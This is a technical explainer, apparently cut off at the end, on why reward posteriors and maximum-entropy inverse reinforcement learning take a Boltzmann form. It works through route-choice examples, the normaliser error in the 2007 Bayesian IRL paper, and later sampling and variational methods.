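# Maximum-entropy arguments for Boltzmann-form posteriors over reward functions

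## Background: rewards, posteriors and the exponential form

A reward function scores states, actions or outcomes, and a system that plans with one aims for the highest score. Few people could write down a reward function for the things they care about, so researchers have built methods to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, which are observed actions or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Preference learning uses comparisons, in which a person judges which of two things is better. The evidence rarely singles out one reward function, so many of these methods keep a probability distribution over the candidates.

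That distribution often appears on the page as an exponential:

p(R) = exp(−βE(R)) / Z

Physicists use the Boltzmann form, p(x) = exp(−βE(x))/Z, for the states of a system in equilibrium at a fixed temperature. E is the energy, β is the inverse temperature, and Z is the sum or integral that normalises the probabilities. One argument for the form appeals to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy the stated constraints. The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but whether the argument applies to a distribution over reward functions depends on which distribution's entropy was maximised.

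### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

Suppose a person walks home by one of three routes: the main road, the river path or the park. An observer considers two candidate reward functions. "Quiet" scores the routes 0, 1 and 2 in that order, and "speed" scores them 2, 1 and 0. Before seeing any walk, the observer has no reason to favour either function and gives each a prior probability of one half.

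The observer also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Say that a person whose true reward function is "quiet" takes the main road with probability 0.12, the river path with 0.27 and the park with 0.62 (the figures are rounded), and that "speed" reverses them. Bayes' rule then combines the two ingredients:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

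Here D is the observed behaviour, and p(D) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates. After one walk through the park, "quiet" has weight 0.62 × 0.5 and "speed" has weight 0.12 × 0.5. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the reward posterior, which is 0.84 for "quiet" and 0.16 for "speed". A second walk through the park would raise "quiet" to about 0.96, while a walk along the river would leave the posterior unchanged, because both candidates give the river the same probability.

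Real demonstrations involve many steps, and an early action may matter only for what it makes possible later. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual treatment, in which a person acts in a known environment of states, actions and transition probabilities. Each action in each state has a Q-value, which is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the chosen actions over the observed steps. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, each of these probabilities is exp(βQ) for the chosen action divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is near zero the choice is close to random, and when β is very large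 the person almost always takes the best action.

Bajgar and colleagues want a distribution because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. The walking example shows this under the Boltzmann choice rule. Adding 10 to every "quiet" score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and normaliser. Doubling every score and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so choices of this kind cannot determine the scale of the reward and the value of β separately.

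### The principle of maximum entropy

The probabilities 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 did not come from watching anyone. They are the solution of a maximum-entropy problem.

The entropy of a distribution that gives each option i probability pᵢ is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all options are equally likely; for three options the maximum is ln 3, about 1.10. Claude Shannon derived this formula in 1948 for communication theory. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes found Shannon's work as a graduate student in statistical mechanics and saw that nothing in it was specific to heat or messages. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed a rule of inference based on entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with the available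 information. He described this distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Statisticians still dispute how general the rule is.

The rule needs testable information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls a piece of information testable if, for any proposed distribution, there is a procedure to determine whether the distribution agrees with it. For example, "The person's average reward per walk is 1.5" is testable, but "The person seemed pleased with the park" is not unless someone specifies how it restricts the probabilities.

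Take then a set of options with rewards rᵢ and a required mean reward m. The task is to maximise H subject to two constraints, Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢrᵢ = m. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches an unknown number to each constraint and adds the result to the entropy:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + β(Σ pᵢrᵢ − m)

At the maximum the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + βrᵢ = 0, and so pᵢ = exp(α − 1) exp(βrᵢ)

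The factor exp(α − 1) is the same for every option. The requirement that the probabilities add to one therefore makes it 1/Z, with Z = Σ exp(βrᵢ), and the result is

pᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Z

With the energy defined as Eᵢ = −rᵢ, this is the Boltzmann form. The exponential appears because the derivative of p ln p contains a logarithm and the constraint is linear in p. A different constraint would put a different function in the exponent. The multiplier β must take the value that makes the mean equal m.

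For the three routes under "quiet", the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and let the required mean be 1.5. Writing x for exp(β), the condition on the mean is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive root is x ≈ 2.30, so β ≈ 0.83, and the probabilities are 1/8.61, 2.30/8.61 and 5.30/8.61, or about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Their entropy is 0.90. Other distributions have the same mean, for instance 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, whose entropy is only 0.80. A required mean of exactly 1 would have given β = 0 and three equal probabilities, and a mean below 1 would have made β negative.

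Setting a derivative to zero finds only a candidate for the maximum. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) shows that the candidate is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this without multipliers. He uses relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two distributions q and p is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Let p be the exponential solution and q any other distribution with the same mean reward. Since ln pᵢ = βrᵢ − ln Z, the average of ln pᵢ depends only on the mean reward and is the same under q as under p. The entropy difference H(p) − H(q) therefore equals the relative entropy of q from p, which is 0.10 when q has probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

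*Thermodynamics and the moment map* (2011) describes the multiplier as a price, the rate at which the greatest attainable entropy changes as the constraint moves. In the walking example, raising the required mean from 1.50 to 1.51 lowers the entropy by about 0.008, which is β times the change in the mean. At the edge of the problem, where the required mean is 2, the only distribution that satisfies the constraint puts all its probability on the park, and no finite β produces that distribution. *The maximum entropy state* points out that, for this reason, the method of multipliers does not always yield the distribution of greatest entropy.

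Maximising plain entropy also treats all options as equal before the constraint is applied. When they are not equal, or the unknown is continuous, the usual generalisation is to minimise relative entropy from a chosen reference distribution a, which gives a(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z. johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?*, describes this as maximum entropy "relative to some prior". Reward parameters are usually continuous, so an exponential over them means little without a stated reference distribution, or base measure.

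### Any positive distribution has the Boltzmann form

The maximum-entropy derivation starts from a constraint and produces an exponential form, but an exponential form alone does not show that a distribution was derived by maximizing entropy.

Any distribution without zeros can be written in the Boltzmann form exp(−βE)/Z by defining the energy E of each option as minus the logarithm of its probability. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give energies of 1.61, 0.69 and 1.20, and setting β = 1 and Z = 1 returns the original probabilities. Toussaint (2024), in *Probabilities, Energy, Boltzmann, and Partition Function*, defines energy this way, up to an arbitrary additive constant. He does so for convenience, because the probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their energies add, and sums are easier to handle than products.

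The probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 can also be derived by maximum entropy. The mean of the three energies under this distribution is 1.03, and maximising the entropy subject to that mean gives the same probabilities back. Lemm's *How to Implement A Priori Information* states the general result that any probability distribution can be treated as the solution of a maximum-entropy problem with a fixed expected energy. The calculation is correct but uninformative, because the energies were themselves computed from the probabilities. The principle is informative only when the rewards and their mean are specified before the probabilities, as in the walking example, where the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 and the mean was 1.5.

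The AI safety researcher davidad wrote in a comment on johnswentworth's essay that every distribution with the same probability-zero sets as the base measure is a Boltzmann distribution, because one can define the energy as minus temperature times log probability. He called this fact useful and underrated, but conceded that it does "somewhat trivialize" Boltzmann and maximum entropy as classes of distributions. He thinks they are better understood as ways of looking at a distribution.

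Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the triviality holds only for a single distribution. For a family of distributions, the property is a real restriction, and he gave mixtures of Gaussian curves as a family that lacks it. A small example shows that he is right. If the energies stay fixed at 1.61, 0.69 and 1.20 and only β varies, β = 2 gives probabilities of about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24. The order of the options is the same at every positive β, since lower energy always means higher probability. No value of β gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because the ratio of the first to the second requires β ≈ −0.56 and the ratio of the first to the third requires β ≈ −2.3. Dymetman gives the general result that, for two members of one exponential family, the logarithm of their ratio is always a constant plus a weighted sum of the same fixed quantities.

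So every distribution without zeros is Boltzmann for some energy function, but data could refute the claim that several distributions share one energy function and differ only in β. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a notebook page that is mostly critical of maximum entropy as a general method of inference. He notes that anyone can obtain a favourite density f by claiming to constrain the mean of log f, but that this will generally not give the right family.

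### The reward posterior has the form automatically

A reward posterior is a probability distribution, so everything above applies to it. Bayes' rule makes the energy explicit. Take minus the logarithm of the numerator:

E(R) = −ln p(D | R) − ln p(R)

With β = 1 and Z = p(D), the expression exp(−E(R)) / Z is Bayes' rule. After one walk through the park, "quiet" has an energy of 0.48 + 0.69 = 1.18 (computed before rounding) and "speed" has 2.15 + 0.69 = 2.85. The difference is 1.67, so the posterior odds of "speed" to "quiet" are exp(−1.67) = 0.19, and the posterior probabilities are again 0.84 for "quiet" and 0.16 for "speed". Treating the prior as the base measure and leaving only the likelihood in the energy is equally legitimate and gives the same posterior.

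None of this depends on the Boltzmann choice rule. Under a cruder rule, the person takes the best route with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, so the likelihood contains no exponential. After a walk through the park, the posterior probability of "quiet" is 0.89, and the posterior still has the Boltzmann form, with energies 0.92 and 3.00. A Boltzmann-form posterior over reward functions is therefore no evidence that anyone maximised the entropy of a distribution over them.

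An example in Jaynes's 1968 paper uses maximum entropy to choose a prior and Bayes' theorem to update it. An impurity atom sits at one of many sites in a crystal, and past X-ray experiments have fixed the average of a certain cosine of its position at 0.3. Jaynes maximises the entropy under that constraint and gets a prior proportional to the exponential of 0.63 times the cosine. He then supposes that someone fires neutrons at the crystal and counts how many it reflects. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by powers of a squared sine and a squared cosine, which come from the assumed probability of reflection. One could take logarithms and include these factors in an energy, but they don't come from maximum entropy.

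### Three distributions that look alike

Much of the confusion in this area comes from formulas that have the same form but describe different things. The walker's choice probabilities are a distribution over behaviour for a fixed reward function, while the reward posterior is a distribution over reward functions given fixed behaviour. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on how people teach by demonstration, uses both. An expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to an exponential of their Q-values, and an observer applies Bayes' rule with a uniform prior to get probabilities for the possible reward functions.

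The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how easily a posterior over reward functions can be confused with a distribution over trajectories. It introduces maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a search for a distribution over reward functions that has maximum entropy and matches the average features of the expert's behaviour. A few lines later, however, it maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, so the exponential form it derives describes behaviour rather than a posterior over rewards.

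The outputs of a trained policy (a system's rule for choosing what to do or say) have another distribution. When developers fine-tune a language model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. They maximise the expected reward minus a weight times the relative entropy from the reference. Dymetman derives the unique optimum, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/weight), divided by a normaliser. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a "Gibbs posterior over outputs". A Gibbs posterior is a prior multiplied by the exponential of minus a scaled loss, where the loss need not come from any likelihood. Here the prior is the reference policy, and the loss is minus the reward. The word "posterior" may mislead, since the reward function is fixed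 from the start and nobody learns anything about what a person wants.

Suppose a navigation app recommends the main road, the river and the park with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its developers train it on the "quiet" scores with a penalty weight of 1.

| Distribution | Ranges over | Held fixed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour given a reward function | The walker's routes | "Quiet", β = 0.83 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.62 |
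| Rewards given behaviour | "Quiet" and "speed" | One walk through the park, the prior, the choice rule | 0.84, 0.16 |
| Outputs of a trained policy | The app's recommendations | "Quiet", the reference policy, the penalty weight | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |

A maximum-entropy argument for the numbers in one row does not carry over to another. The walker's row follows from a constraint on mean reward. The middle row follows from Bayes' rule and would have the Boltzmann form even if the walker's row did not come from maximum entropy. The app's row solves a closely related problem, a trade-off between reward and relative entropy, but the developers choose the weight instead of deriving it from a measured average.

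### Signs, temperatures and the questions to ask

Authors differ on the sign in the exponent and on whether the parameter is a temperature or its inverse. Lin, in *The why of "Boltzmann"-type distributions*, gives Jaynes's argument with a plus sign, as Jaynes did in 1968. Papers on fine-tuning often divide the reward by β, which makes β a temperature. *Showing versus Doing* divides by a parameter λ and calls it an inverse temperature, but λ behaves like a temperature, since the expert becomes perfectly reliable as λ goes to zero.

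From here on, the Boltzmann form is exp(−βE) / Z relative to a stated base measure, so lower energy means higher probability. When the exponent contains a reward r, the energy is E = −r, and exp(−βE) equals exp(βr). The parameter β always multiplies the energy or reward, and a larger β gives a more concentrated distribution. A formula that divides by a temperature T can be converted to this form by setting β = 1/T.

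The terms "energy" and "temperature" do not by themselves imply a physical interpretation. Toussaint remarks that temperature in AI is often a freely chosen scaling factor, whereas for a physical system in equilibrium, a separate account explains why the exponential form holds and what β measures.

For any exponential that turns up in the study of learned rewards, then, there are four things to find out:

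- What does the distribution range over: behaviour, reward functions, or the outputs of a policy?
- Which constraint, if any, did someone impose, and did it come from outside the calculation?
- Where does the exponential come from: a maximisation of entropy, an assumed choice rule, or a logarithm taken of Bayes' rule?
- What fixes the inverse temperature: a measured average, a fit to data, or somebody's choice?

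## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: a posterior written with an energy

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods returned a single reward function. They described the underlying model with an energy and a temperature. They used a distribution because demonstrations are ambiguous. In their four-state example, the expert's best action in one state leads at random to that same state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the expert's behaviour.

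### The expert model and its energy

An expert acts in an environment whose transition probabilities the learner knows. Each state has a reward between −Rmax and Rmax. The learner sees a list O of pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), where aᵢ is the action the expert took in state sᵢ. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, not just exploring, and that its policy doesn't change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate pairs.

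The quality of an action is its Q-value, written Q* because it assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. When rewards belong to states, it is

Q*(s, a, R) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of V*(s′, R))

Here s′ is the next state, V* is the value of the best policy from there, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose a walker stands at a junction with reward 0. A café on the left has reward 1, and the walk ends there. A street on the right has reward 0 and leads to a lake with reward 2, where the walk also ends. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 0.9 for turning left and 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for turning right, even though the street itself has reward 0.

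The probability of each observed pair is then

p(sᵢ, aᵢ | R) = exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Zᵢ

where α is Ramachandran and Amir's letter for the rationality coefficient. The walker turns right with probability 0.67 if α = 1, and 0.97 if α = 5. The paper does not derive the exponential from a constraint on mean reward or from anything else. The larger Q* is, the likelier the action should be, and more so when the expert is more capable; the authors chose an exponential because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Other rules would satisfy the same assumptions. The expert might, for instance, add normally distributed noise to each Q-value and take the action with the largest total.

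Multiplying over the observations gives exp(αE(O, R)) / Z, where E(O, R) is the sum of the Q* values of the observed pairs. Ramachandran and Amir call this a "Boltzmann-type distribution" with energy E and temperature 1/α. Their energy has the opposite sign to the physical one, since behaviour with a higher E is more probable. In the convention used so far, the energy is −E. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, which is equation 3 of their paper:

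p(R | O) = exp(αE(O, R)) P(R) / Z′

P(R) is the prior, and Z′ is a normalising constant.

### Maximum entropy appears only in the prior

The paper mentions the principle of maximum entropy once, in discussing priors. According to the paper, the principle permits the assumption, in the absence of other information, that the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. Independence follows if the distribution of each state's reward is fixed separately, because the joint distribution with the greatest entropy is then the product of these distributions. The distributions are identical if the constraints are the same for every state. Neither argument determines what the common distribution should be.

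Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors over rewards. With no prior information, one can use a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax, which has the greatest entropy on that interval, although this result depends on how the reward is parametrised. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning problems with a few valuable goal states. The Gaussian has maximum entropy for a fixed mean and variance, but they choose it because it suits problems with sparse rewards, not because of its entropy.

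Ramachandran and Amir also borrow the Ising prior from the physics of magnets. In a simulated adventure game, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. For example, whether the door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure. The Ising prior represents these correlations with the exponential of two weighted sums, one of products of neighbouring rewards and one of the rewards themselves. The weights are called coupling and magnetisation, respectively. This is a Boltzmann form directly over reward functions. One could derive it by maximising entropy with the average of each sum fixed, but Ramachandran and Amir adopt it by analogy. They report that it recovered rewards significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors.

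### A normaliser that depends on the reward

Equation 3 contains a mistake, or at least a misleading abbreviation. Each Zᵢ is a sum of exp(αQ*(s, a, R)) over every action the expert could have taken. These terms depend on R, so Zᵢ does too, and it belongs inside the likelihood. The printed posterior has only the constant Z′, which could absorb the Zᵢ only if they did not vary with R.

In a one-step example, an expert chooses three times between A and B, with rewards r_A and r_B between −1 and 1, and takes A each time. If we ignore discounting, the Q-value of each option is its reward. With α = 1, the probability of choosing A once is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), which is the sigmoid function σ(r_A − r_B). With a uniform prior, the correct posterior is therefore proportional to σ(r_A − r_B)³, but the printed form is proportional to exp(3r_A), which does not depend on r_B.

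| r_A, r_B | Correct weight, σ(r_A − r_B)³ | Printed weight, exp(3r_A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.68 | 20.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.125 | 20.1 |
| 0, −1 | 0.39 | 1 |

Rewards of 1 and −1 make three choices of A about 5.5 times as likely as rewards of 1 and 1, under which the expert would choose at random, but the printed form gives the two pairs equal weight. The error is larger in the last row, where rewards of 0 and −1 should be favored over rewards of 1 and 1 by about 3 to 1, but the printed form favors rewards of 1 and 1 by 20 to 1.

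Q* is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect after the action. Every reward has a nonnegative weight in that sum, so raising a state's reward can never lower Q*. With a uniform prior, the printed posterior is therefore highest when every state has the maximal reward, whatever the expert did. Under that reward function all actions are equally good, so it explains no behaviour. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and three observations, adding just 0.1 to every reward raises each Q* by 1 and multiplies the printed density by about 20, although no choice probability changes.

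The error is only partly visible in the posterior mean. In the one-step example, the printed form gives mean rewards of 0.67 for A and 0 for B, while the correct posterior gives 0.35 and −0.35. Both rank A above B, but the printed form misses the evidence against the option that the expert rejected, so B stays at its prior mean.

The proof of the paper's Theorem 4, which bounds the time needed to sample from the posterior, suggests that this was more than a slip of notation. It sets aside the uniform prior and "the normalizing constant" and works with αE alone. The theorem would still hold after a correction, with larger constants, because it assumes rewards so small that the posterior is nearly flat with or without the Zᵢ.

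### What later authors wrote

Later papers usually print the likelihood with its normaliser, as the product over observations of

exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(sᵢ, b, R))

where b runs over all actions available in the state. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present this as the likelihood of the 2007 method and do not remark on the difference. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the same. The correction costs almost nothing when actions are few, since it needs only the Q-values of the alternatives.

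Hoegerman and Losey come closest to an explicit warning in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*. They study robots that learn from whole trajectories, where the normaliser is an integral over every trajectory the person could have shown. They prove that a learner may ignore the normaliser if it is the same for all reward parameters, and argue that this rarely holds. They note that some methods may not account for the normaliser, but don't single out equation 3. Their list of such methods includes the paper by Brown and colleagues, which does write out the normaliser.

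In their working example, a person shows a robot at what angle to hold a cup, and the robot considers two reward functions. One is highest when the cup is horizontal and the other when it is vertical, but the "horizontal" function has lower values overall. Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, the rationality coefficient is 1, and the priors are equal. With their reward functions, the correct probability of "horizontal" is 0.95. Without the normalisers it is 0.03, because the "horizontal" function's lower overall values wrongly reduce its probability.

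Hoegerman and Losey tested several ways of handling the unknown normaliser on three simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 simulated people per task who each gave three demonstrations. Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors in the inferred reward parameters throughout. Their own method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, gave the smallest errors. It draws an artificial demonstration for each proposed reward function and uses it to cancel the unknown normalisers. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann choice rule exactly, so these results test the computation but not whether people follow the rule. Hoegerman and Losey also had ten volunteers physically correct a robot arm. Double Metropolis-Hastings again had the lowest error when the robot treated successive corrections as connected.

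Equation 3 can also be read as a Gibbs posterior whose loss is minus the sum of the Q* values. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 2007 method as using Q* "within a Gibbs posterior framework". Read this way, the equation is a coherent way to update a distribution, but the loss is a poor one because it is smallest for reward functions that are high everywhere.

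Mandyam and colleagues raise a different objection, that a likelihood built from Q* may produce irrational updates, in which evidence that should lower the probability of a set of reward functions raises it. Their counterexample depends on an arithmetic error. They compare e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), which they give as 0.3873, with a second quantity of 0.3775. The first is about 0.269, which is less than the second, so the example does not show an irrational update.

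### The temperature and the scale of the rewards

Even with the normaliser restored, the likelihood depends only on the product of α and R, so no number of demonstrations can separate the two. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every Q* by the same number, so the trade-off between β and the scale of the scores in the walking example also holds over many steps. A value for α or the temperature is therefore meaningful only after someone fixes the units of reward.

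In practice the prior fixes them. With a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, the product of α and Rmax is what matters. Ramachandran and Amir note that, strictly speaking, α is another unknown on which the probabilities depend, but they treat it as a parameter for simplicity.

Other authors choose a value for α. In gridworlds (small boards on which an agent moves from square to square) with rewards between 0 and 1, Mandyam and colleagues set α to 1 for the methods that use Q*. With rewards in that range, a person choosing once between two options takes the better one with probability at most 0.73. Hoegerman and Losey used 5 for noisy people and 25 for consistent ones, after preliminary runs in which behaviour was almost random below 5 and always optimal above 25. The values in the two papers can't be compared directly as measures of rationality because the rewards are on different scales.

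The 2007 paper itself has this problem. Theorem 4 requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir say that this is not really a restriction, because one can scale the rewards up again after computing the posterior mean. That would be true if α grew as the rewards shrank, but the proof keeps α fixed. With 100 states, Rmax = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.2, so an expert with two options picks the better one with probability at most 0.55. Scaling up the mean afterwards does not change the model's assumption that the expert acts almost at random. If α grows with N to compensate, the bound on the sampling time grows exponentially.

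### PolicyWalk and the experiments of 2007

The mean of a posterior over the rewards of many states has no simple formula, so the 2007 method draws samples from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Such methods move through the space of possible rewards, spending time in each region in proportion to its probability. They need only the ratio of the posterior at two points, so the constant Z′ cancels, although a normaliser that depends on R does not.

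Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Start from a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector, and compute the Q-values of the current policy under it.
3. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy, starting from the old one.
4. Move to the new vector with probability equal to the ratio of new to old posterior density, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1.

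The third step reduces computation because a small change in the rewards often leaves the best policy unchanged. After many iterations, the learner averages the reward vectors it has visited. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the optimal policy for the mean reward function also minimises the expected loss in value over the posterior.

They tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a learning program stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their graphs show substantially lower reward error and policy loss for the Bayesian method than for an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They report that PolicyWalk sampled equation 3 with a uniform prior. Either the program kept the Zᵢ that the equation omits, or averaging hid the effect of omitting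 them.

The posterior mean can lead to a wrong action even with the correct likelihood. Choi and Kim describe a chain of five states with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. The optimal action in every state is to try to move right. Although the demonstrations show this action in every state and the prior is centred on the true rewards, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean takes the wrong action at the left end. This is consistent with the 2007 theorem, which concerns the average loss over the posterior, not the loss under the true rewards.

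Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward function. In gridworlds with a Gaussian prior, its policy lost less value than the posterior mean's policy in all four settings where they could run both; with a uniform prior, it did so in three. Under equation 3 as printed, this approach would be useless with a uniform prior, because setting every reward to its maximum would always be a most probable answer.

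### How researchers compute reward posteriors now

Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but recovering rewards from Q-values takes only simple arithmetic. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this asymmetry in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a set of Q-values and subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each to obtain the reward. It then evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood, including the per-state normaliser, on the Q-values. A further factor corrects for the change of variables.

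ValueWalk makes its proposals by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates an imaginary particle whose potential energy is minus the logarithm of the posterior density. The particle can travel far and still arrive somewhere probable. To see how much of the gain came from this technique, the authors also fitted it to PolicyWalk. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw:

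| Sampler | Gridworld with 9 states | With 36 states | With 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

On the smallest board, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors from 50 demonstrated steps. The goal square had a true reward of 10, but its posterior also included mildly negative values. The episode ends at that square, so an expert who heads for it may be seeking a reward or escaping penalties elsewhere.

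Variational inference is a faster approach that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, uses normal distributions and a single estimate of the Q-function. On the same board, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's posterior was far too narrow and made the true rewards of both the goal and a hazardous square extremely improbable. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk came close to expert performance with fewer demonstrations, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

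Kernel density methods drop the Boltzmann choice rule. The 2025 revision of *KD-BIRL*, by Mandyam, Li and colleagues, assumes that the learner has demonstrations from several training tasks with known reward functions. The method estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward function from what experts did in similar states under similar reward functions, giving closer matches more weight. This likelihood contains neither Q* nor α, though the user must choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. The posterior still has a Boltzmann form in the trivial sense that any positive distribution does.

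The authors prove that with enough data the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that produce the expert's behaviour, provided that the training reward functions cover the space of possibilities well. The training reward functions in their experiments covered that space much more sparsely. On a board with 25 squares and three training reward functions, the posterior mean put the highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong in some other squares. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four training reward functions. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, the resulting policies generally lost less value than those from AVRIL.

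Work from 2026 still uses both sampling and variational approximation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time and is unrelated to Gibbs posteriors. Bajgar and colleagues' variational method, published the same year, again uses Q-values.

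## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: a distribution over behaviour

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived an exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, whereas Ramachandran and Amir had assumed theirs a year earlier. Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of a distribution over paths, the sequences of states and actions a person might follow, rather than over reward functions. Their method returns a single reward function.

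### Reward weights as Lagrange multipliers

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They described each road segment by features such as road type and number of lanes, and assumed that a segment's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The reward of a path ζ is then θ·f(ζ), where θ is the list of weights and f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along the path.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed in 2004 that a learner should look for behaviour with the same average features as the demonstrations. When the reward is linear in the features, such behaviour earns the demonstrator's average reward whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over paths share the same averages, and the 2004 method gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) subject to

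Σ P(ζ) = 1 and Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

where f̃ is the average of f over the demonstrated paths. The calculation is the one for the three walking routes, with one multiplier for each feature instead of a single β. When the transitions are deterministic, so that each action has one certain result, the solution is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′

The reward weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints that match the observed feature averages. The inputs were a list of paths, their features and those averages, with no reward function. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) conclude that interpreting the weights as rewards is still "(somewhat) justified", because computing the distribution for a given θ is a planning problem in which θ·f takes the place of the reward.

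### Fitting the weights is maximum likelihood

Suppose someone skips the entropy argument, assumes the exponential model and fits θ by maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

and its derivative with respect to θ is f̃ minus the average features that the model predicts. At the maximum the two are equal, which is the constraint of the entropy problem. The two procedures therefore give the same weights.

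Suppose the only feature in the walking example is quietness, which is 0 for the main road, 1 for the river and 2 for the park. One person walks three times through the park and once along the main road. Another walks twice through the park and twice along the river. Both have an average quietness of 1.5, so both get θ = 0.83 and the same predicted probabilities of 0.12 for the main road, 0.27 for the river and 0.62 for the park, although the first person never walked along the river. In both cases, the average log-likelihood at the maximum is −0.90, which is the negative of the fitted distribution's entropy. By the duality of maximum entropy and maximum likelihood, the greatest entropy that the constraint allows equals the smallest average log loss that the exponential family can reach on the data.

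The weights θ combine the inverse temperature β with the scale of the rewards, so the model has no separate β. The observed averages determine the size of θ.

Four walks with an average of 1.5 and 400 walks with the same average also give the same θ. A reward posterior would distinguish them, but it requires a prior p(θ):

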